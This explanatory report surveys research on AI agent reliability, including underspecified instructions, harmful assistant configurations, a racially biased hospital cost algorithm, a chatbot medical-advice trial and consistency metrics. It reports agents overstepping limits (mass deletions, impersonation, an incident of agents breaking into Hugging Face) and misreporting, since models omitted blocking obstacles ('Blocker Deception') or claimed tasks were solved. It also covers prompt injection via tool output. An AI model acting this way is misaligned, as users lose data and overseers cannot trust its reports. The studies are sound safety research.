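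The researchers also gave 117 confirmed wordings to seven other agents, three times each, and the results are a better sign that the problem is general. Depending on the agent, 35.0% to 53.8% of the wordings caused harm in at least one of the three runs. Identical runs can end differently, so counting any harmful run raises the figure. Wordings that worked on Opus generally transferred better than those that worked on Haiku.

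The study also defines its subject more narrowly than UnderSpecBench does. Jones and colleagues exclude mistakes that better skills would probably fix, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent means to save a file. They look for cases in which the agent deliberately took a harmful step because it had misread what the user wanted, and use its written reasoning, where available, to distinguish these cases from skill errors. Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led agents to delete too much. The agents did not reliably preserve data or limit changes when nobody had told them to.

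### Personal assistants and their standing settings

An agent's instructions can also be incomplete long before anyone gives it a task. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can handle a user's email, messages and files, keeps its personality, memory and a checklist of recurring tasks in files the user can edit. Users can also install "skills", which are written instructions for using a particular service. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) tested whether innocent-looking settings could lead such an assistant to do harm nobody had asked for.

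Researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills from a public collection and had a language model propose harmful actions for each, 1,590 in total. One proposed action, for a skill that controls speakers, was raising the volume to unsafe levels. A search program then edited the assistant's files, ran the assistant with simulated tools, and kept the most promising versions for further changes. It could try up to 125 configurations.

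The search produced the harmful action in 39.2% of cases, and 75.1% of skills had at least one such case. Successful configurations changed 2.5 files on average. Across five fairly small open models, tested on a reduced set of 25 skills, the success rate ranged from 32.5% to 75.3%. As with AutoElicit, the size of the search matters, because if each configuration had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 125 attempts would be enough to reach 39%.

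A separate judge model rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign, a lenient standard that required only that they neither request the harm directly nor use manipulation. In one case, the assistant deleted messages en masse on Slack, a workplace chat service, after the search had added a "Digital Hygiene" principle that presented unprompted deletion as a core skill and discouraged requests for confirmation. A user who wrote that principle would have more or less given permission. The user is harder to blame in other cases, such as one in which the assistant impersonated someone in a public Slack channel without any change to its files.

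Nöther and colleagues also compared their search with deliberate attacks on 100 skills. Directly telling the assistant to do harm worked in 1.3% of cases, because it usually refused, and hiding malicious instructions in a tool's output worked in 7.8%. They suggest that a badly configured agent is a greater risk than an attacker. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion unless the attackers also get 125 refined attempts, as the search did. It does show that an agent can refuse an openly harmful request and still do the same thing by accident.

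Scheduled work was a particular weakness. The file of recurring tasks had been altered in 68.7% of the successful configurations, and the assistant seldom contacted the user before acting when it ran from that file. The assistant could also make its mistakes worse. After an unclear instruction led it to message the wrong person, it sent many follow-up emails.

The three studies agree that harmless requests can lead agents to do damage, but their percentages answer different questions.

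| | Ji and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Nöther and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Wording of one instruction | Wording of one instruction | Standing settings, and sometimes the task |
| How it varies | 32 wordings fixed in advance | Search of up to 10 rounds | Search of up to 125 configurations |
| Setting | Containers with some simulated services | Desktop applications | Simulated tools |
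| Who decides whether harm occurred | A program with fixed rules | Language models, with human checks | A language model, with human checks |
| What the rate measures | Oversteps across a fixed set of wordings | Searches that find a harmful wording | Searches that find a harmful configuration |

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

Newer models may be much better at staying within their limits. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test based on an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model that faces a hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but incomplete instructions are a different problem, because a model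 can respect the limits it is given and still guess which branch a user meant.

An agent that stays within its limits can also fail in ways the user does not notice. Suppose a manager asks for the total sales from three monthly files, and the March file is missing. The agent could search for it in folders it is not authorized to open, stop and report that the file is missing, or add up the other two months and hand over the result without comment. UnderSpecBench would not detect the third response as a failure, because the agent deletes nothing and crosses no boundary, but the manager would have a wrong total and no reason to check it.

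In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' safety documentation, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a chapter on this problem called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI was testing its own products, but it had little to gain from publishing an unfavourable result.

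The models' actions improved while their disclosures got worse, which makes the models hard to judge by a single safety score. Nöther and colleagues saw a milder form of the disclosure problem, in which assistants declared a task solved despite errors.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, which fits the evidence that a harness can change whether a model raises a concern. Companies that run the models in their own software may have to write similar instructions themselves. Such instructions only make omissions less likely, just as the written rules at PocketOS only discouraged a deletion.

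### The price of a question

The obvious remedy is to have agents ask more, but questions cost time and attention. Let q be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

(1 − q) × L > c.

Suppose it takes five minutes to ask the user a question. If a wrong guess would delete temporary files that take ten minutes to rebuild, the agent should act without asking whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong guess would take down a live database for two days, it should be more than 99.8% sure. An agent that requires the same confidence in both cases asks too often about the temporary files or too rarely about the database.

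UnderSpecBench gives a rough estimate of how often agents act on the wrong object. With the vaguest targets, they did so in about three-quarters of the runs in which they took any action. At that rate, an agent should ask a question first unless asking is more than three-quarters as bad as making the mistake. With an exact target, the rate fell to about 10%, so asking is worthwhile only if the mistake would be more than ten times as bad as asking.

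The formula assumes an attentive user. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but people who nearly always click "yes" are likely to stop reading them. If the user answers correctly with probability a, asking is worthwhile when (a − q) × L > c. An agent that is 90% sure therefore gains nothing by asking a user who is right 90% of the time, however much is at stake.

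The form of the question therefore matters. A tired user can approve "May I delete this branch?" without looking, but has to read "Which of these three branches did you mean?" to answer it. The number of questions also matters, because ten agents that each ask six an hour produce one a minute, and one person answering them all will soon have a backlog, as Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco blackout.

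Some evidence suggests that agents can learn when to ask questions. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested a multi-agent coding system that asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The system outperformed a comparison set-up that scored 61.2%, and closed the gap with agents that had received full instructions. However, fixing code is a relatively low-risk test, because a wrong assumption usually leads to a failed attempt rather than the loss of someone's data. There is also little research on how much unnecessary questions slow people down.

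Agents can also reduce the need to ask. They can often look up the missing fact, for example by checking who created a branch, or lower L by choosing a step that the user can reverse. Reversible steps help most with scheduled tasks, which may run while the user is asleep. For example, an agent can move old files to a holding folder and ask in the morning whether to delete them.

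## Medical AI: a misleading prediction target and a trial with the public

The developers of an American hospital algorithm gave it a clearly defined target, unlike the incomplete instructions given to the coding agents. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did so accurately. But hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed extra care. People who need a lot of care do not always get it, so their costs can be low even when their needs are high.

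Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied an algorithm at a large academic hospital, which used its scores to help decide who joined a programme for people with complex illnesses. The programme offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments, which are expensive, so hospitals reserve them for a few patients. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

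The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending for the next year. The data covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors received background information on the other patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enrol them.

Outsiders rarely get to examine a commercial algorithm this closely. The researchers had its scores, its inputs and its target, and could compare them with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

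### Why accurate predictions picked the wrong people

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. Patient A lives near the hospital and gets all of it. Patient B works two jobs, has no car and gets 60% of it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Care needed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Care received, and so the actual cost | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicted cost | $10,000 | $6,000 |
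| Extra help, if the cut-off is $8,000 | Yes | No |

Both predictions are exactly right, yet the patient who struggles to reach a doctor gets no help. B receives only 60% of the care they need, so they would have to need $13,333 of care to reach the $8,000 cut-off. Among people with the same score, those who receive a smaller share of the care they need are therefore sicker. A more accurate algorithm would not help B, because it would only predict the $6,000 more reliably.

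Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the hospital's records. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialist visits but higher for emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, time off work, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

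The usual check, which compares predicted costs with actual ones, would not have revealed the problem. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent the bias, because it came from using cost as the prediction target.

A fair selection would have included more Black patients than the algorithm did, even though they already made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically and only about 12% of the sample. This is because Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients.

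### Changing the target

How many more Black patients would qualify is harder to determine. The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap would have been equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance. It also did not move up any sick White patients who were below the cut-off. The 46.5% figure therefore measures how large the bias was, but it is a poor forecast of whom a better algorithm would select.

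The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the prediction target. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
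|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the group still accounted for almost as much avoidable spending.

That weakens the main defence of predicting costs, which is that the programme was partly meant to save money. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care, so a hospital interested only in its budget would do better to predict avoidable costs. Doing so would also bring more Black patients into the programme. The original choice was still understandable, partly because a Society of Actuaries review had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

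Even illness is only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, but some may be too ill for an extra nurse to help much.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but, like Waymo's remote assistants, did little to make up for the software's weakness. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have given 26.9%.

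After the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on existing records and hoped to build it into a later version of the algorithm.

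The researchers also offered other organisations free help to remove bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) now uses the cost algorithm as its example of a biased target and advises developers to check whether their own target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. Routine checking has progressed more slowly. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) points out that there was still no agreed numerical method for checking whether models already in use are biased. Such models are common. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for care reported using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

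The difference in spending that caused the bias also persists, and it varies by area. AJMC's *Addressing racial disparities in health care expenditures* reports that in rich, mostly White areas, annual spending was an estimated $2,145 lower for Black adults than for White adults, despite similar health. In the most integrated areas, the difference was $79. A developer who kept costs as the target and added a fixed amount to Black patients' scores would therefore overcorrect in some areas and undercorrect in others.

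### A trial of chatbots with 1,298 people

The public can now consult medical AI directly, without a hospital in between. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether this helps people decide what to do about their symptoms. (LLMs are large language models.)

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

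Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache while at the cinema with friends. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition that influenced their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. An answer earned credit if it included at least one condition from their lists. Each group supplied 600 answers.

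The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario straight to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, though these figures imply that fewer than half of that group did so. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

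The gap between 95% and 35%, which has drawn the most attention, probably exaggerates how much accuracy fell when people used the models. A single matching condition earned full credit, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when working alone, the scoring explains part of the gap.

The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose one of five options. It also matters more, because a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the illness. The models alone chose the right level in 56.3% of cases on average, about 12 points more than the best group of users, though the difference between Llama 3 and its users was not statistically significant. Even with every relevant fact, the models chose the wrong level in 44% of cases, so better communication would not have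 been enough.

### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues found that the models, working alone, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one 68.6% of the time on average (65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+). Participants named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the models conversed with participants, and by at least another 34 between those conversations and the participants' final answers.

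To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out important details. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never added anything. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which pointed to the diagnosis.

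Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no rather than a list of possible causes. One participant seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes. Two replies were almost entirely about a minor detail ("Saudi Arabia" in one case). In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

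In the most alarming example, two people were given the headache scenario, which described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That detail may have changed the answer, though Bean and colleagues present the difference as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. Either way, GPT-4o should have asked the first person how the headache began.

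The larger loss happened after the chatbot had suggested a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given a correct answer about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points. Asked to justify their choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

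Users' opinions of the chatbots were a poor guide to whether the chatbots had helped them. People in the GPT-4o group did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

Medical training doesn't fully prevent this problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

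### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often use questions from medical licensing exams to show that a model is ready for medical work. Bean and colleagues gave the same models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores poorly predicted how well their users would do. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while under 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

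Whoever writes an exam question picks out the symptoms that matter, describes them precisely and lists the possible answers. These steps were most of what the participants failed at. They had to pick out the symptoms themselves, from scenarios that deliberately included irrelevant details about the patient's life, as a real situation would. An exam also doesn't test whether anyone understood the answer or acted on it.

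Simulated patients were a poor substitute for the real participants. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. It chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates. The simulated patients' choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right or all ten were wrong about the level of care, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

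A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and can describe it easily. A real patient may get bored, forget to mention a stiff neck, or decide in advance that the problem is stress. Developers could improve these simulations by giving the patients such habits, but they would first have to learn from real users which habits matter.

The simulations also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues report no relationship between simulated and human scores for naming conditions. That claim is a little too strong, because each comparison used only ten scenarios and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest relationship. The simulations still clearly overestimated how well people would do, which is the more dangerous error before a release.

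The trial also had limits, because its participants earned £2.25 for imagining an illness. A person in real pain might read a chatbot's answer more carefully, or panic and not read it at all. A real patient can also check whether bright light hurts if a chatbot asks, but participants could answer only from the scenario. The trial shows that people with a written description struggled to use these chatbots, and real patients might do better or worse.

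### A wrong target and an incomplete test

Both systems served people badly despite scoring well, but they would need different repairs. Even if the hospital had had perfect data and every doctor had followed the scores exactly, the cost algorithm would still have passed over Patient B, because its developers had built it to predict the wrong thing. In the trial, about 95% of participants would have named a relevant condition if they had typed in the whole scenario and copied down the reply. The exams correctly measured the chatbots' knowledge, but nobody had tested whether users would obtain it.

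Testing the cost algorithm with its users would not have exposed its fault unless the testers also measured how ill the patients were, because the doctors used it as intended and its cost predictions were accurate. Detecting a wrong prediction target requires a separate measure of what people need, which in this case came from the medical records. For the chatbots, the obvious missing evidence was a trial with ordinary people. Raising their exam scores further would not have changed how people and chatbots talked to each other.

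The two problems can also occur together. If a company trains its chatbot to do well on exams because people judge medical chatbots by exams, the training target will also leave out whatever the exams leave out.

### Newer models and structured conversations

The models in the trial are now more than two years old, and today's are far more capable. Bean and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such gains would reach users. Their figures suggest that greater medical knowledge could add very little to naming conditions, since the old models alone were only five points short of a perfect score. Most of the possible gain there lies in asking better questions and giving answers that people can use. A more knowledgeable model could help a good deal with judging the level of care, which the old models got wrong nearly half the time.

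*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a different conversation helps. The researchers built an AI agent that prepares people for a doctor's appointment. It asks about their health, explains what to expect, provides relevant information, helps them rank their questions for the doctor and writes a summary. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults held 866 conversations with either this agent or a chatbot that ran on the same language model with minimal instructions.

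The agent did significantly better in both blinded clinicians' ratings and participants' own reports. Both versions used the same model, so greater medical knowledge can't explain the difference. The result fits the Oxford transcripts, in which people often left out symptoms until asked. All versions scored highly for medical safety.

The result does not show that the gap has closed. Tan and colleagues measured how well people were prepared for an appointment, whereas participants in the earlier trial had to decide whether they needed one. They also compared two chatbots only with each other, so the study can't show whether either is better than a search engine or a handwritten list. The clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the participants', so a developer who used one set as a stand-in for both might raise those ratings without raising the others.

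Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a smaller study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The result is encouraging, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out an occasional serious failure. If one conversation in 33 needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98. The study's conditions also differed from home use, where most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain have no doctor watching.

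There is little research on what people do after they consult a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care relied largely on what participants said they intended to do. Neither the Google Health study nor the clinic study measured how often unaided users chose the right level of care, so it remains unknown whether newer models have narrowed the gap.

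Sources also disagree about who should fix the problem. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the problem to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the AI has the knowledge, "but people struggle to get useful advice from it". Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, wants the public to learn how to use these tools.

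Redesigning the conversation so that the chatbot asks for the relevant details seems a better first step than teaching people what to report. Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which details matter. A chatbot that does the same can help people who have had no lessons, or who are too ill or frightened to remember them. Some teaching would surely help too, such as advice to describe every symptom and when it started.

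A new version of the Oxford trial could test this directly by giving one group a current model as an ordinary chatbot, a second group the same model with instructions to interview the user first, and a third group no chatbot. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, conversations and code, which makes the trial easier to repeat. But newer models may have seen the published scenarios in training, so the researchers would need to write new ones.

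## Measuring whether agents succeed every time

In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people who described almost the same headache. Asking the question only once would not have revealed this inconsistency.

Consistency is whether a system gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions, so testers have to run each task several times to measure it. But agent benchmarks usually report a single average from a single run, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

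### One success in five, or five in five

If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k tries succeed, called pass^k, is pᵏ. With a 90% chance of success per try, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is about 59%.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters when someone can pick out the good attempt. For example, a programmer who asks for five versions of a function and tests them all needs only one that works. But an airline's refund agent gives each customer one answer, and five customers with the same valid claim should all get their money, so the measure that matters there is the chance that every attempt succeeds.

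The average alone doesn't determine either figure. The table compares two imaginary agents, each of which attempts 100 tasks five times.

| | Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Agent B always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five | 99.999% | 90% |
| Five successes in five | 59% | 90% |

Agent B is much easier to manage because its owner can find the ten tasks it fails and give them to a person. Agent A might fail any task tomorrow, including one it completed today. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish between the two agents.

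### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other fields where failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the main formulas, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

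| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | For outcomes, (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up under reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)² |
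| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

Predictability consists of calibration and discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and a company needs it to send the doubtful cases to a person.

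The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts all four dimensions and adds two more for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. The first is whether the system can recover from a failure; slow recovery caused most of the harm at PocketOS. The second is whether people can govern the system.

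This framework measures safety only against rules that the testers wrote down in advance, so it would miss violations of any limit they hadn't thought to include. The Princeton team argues that its measures could have exposed the weakness behind Replit's database deletion before release. That is plausible, since a ban on deleting the database is an obvious rule to test, but the team made this judgement in hindsight and did not run the Replit agent.

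### The corrected consistency formula

The formula for outcome consistency changed between the first draft and the final version, after four readers independently noticed a mistake.

If p is the share of runs that succeed, pass/fail results have a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. The corrected formula divides the observed variance by 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a p of 0.8 and a score of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five gives 0.04, and five out of five gives 1.

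The draft divided by p(1 − p) instead of 0.25. It also used a variance formula meant for estimating the spread of a larger population, which gives a result 25% higher than the observed variance when there are five runs. For four successes in five runs, the ratio was 0.20 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25 and the score was 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the program raised to 0. Every other task with both successes and failures also scored 0, so an agent that nearly always succeeded scored no better than one that succeeded half the time.

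A high corrected score doesn't mean that an agent succeeds, because an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect 1. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which solved 80.0%. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful, but its score drops from 1 to 0.

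Using five runs also inflates an agent's score. An agent with a true 80% chance of success will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck and score 1. Over many such tasks, its score would average about 0.49, well above the 0.36 that its true success rate implies.

### Fifteen models and two benchmarks

The experiment tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

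Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had a language model reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those real users write. They made tools fail at random, renamed data fields, and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model read the records and looked for rules the agent had broken.

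Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Recent models broke fewer rules, though they still made incorrect charges and refunds, the most common violation. Their confidence also matched their actual success rates more closely. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and the most accurate agent on the leaderboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models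 were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Rewording the instructions badly hurt some models' performance, while tool failures hardly affected most of them. The researchers find this contrast counterintuitive, but their test of tool failures seems to have been mild. It introduced a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program then retries up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would face a fault in about 2% of its calls. Near-perfect scores here are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a real outage.

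The final version also closed three leaks of GAIA's answers. The agent had access to a folder with a file that contained the correct answer to its task. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task came from a known test. Agents also sometimes went straight to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time is both accurate and consistent, so leaks can inflate both scores. The audit also found that a missing software component made the agent fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfect consistency.

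Errors in the answer key can also distort the results by making an agent look overconfident when it correctly solves a task and says so. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for nearly every agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out more generally that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, the judge and the running time allowed.

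### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Rates of improvement in reliability and accuracy are hard to compare because the two are on different scales. An agent that solves one task in six already has an overall reliability of 0.69, so its reliability has less room to rise than its accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, more accurate agents also tend to be more reliable (correlation of about 0.92).

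| Score | Six agents above 65% accuracy | Four agents below 45% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.84–0.87 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Consistency | 0.72–0.84 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Predictability | 0.79–0.84 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Robustness | 0.94–0.97 | 0.84–0.95 |

Most of the difference is in predictability, and that score rises almost automatically with accuracy. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and solves 30% of them scores 0.43. If it solves 80% at the same confidence, it scores 0.83, even though it is no better at judging itself. The predictability score therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

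Consistency is the better evidence for their argument. The consistency ranges of the more and less accurate agents overlap heavily, even though the more accurate agents solve far more tasks. Some of the overlap comes from weak agents that fail consistently, but an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and varies from run to run still has a problem that its accuracy does not show.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

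All the models in the Princeton study now have successors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

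Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From those runs, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
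|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences on one try become large ones over 16, as they do in long chains of steps. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try, as the simple formula assumes, it would get all 16 right in only 70% of families. It actually does so in 92.4%, because its failures are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong every time. Asking it again would almost never help, since the questions it gets right at least once in four tries outnumber those it gets right all four times by only 0.4%. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is much more like Agent A, and a second try often changes its answer.

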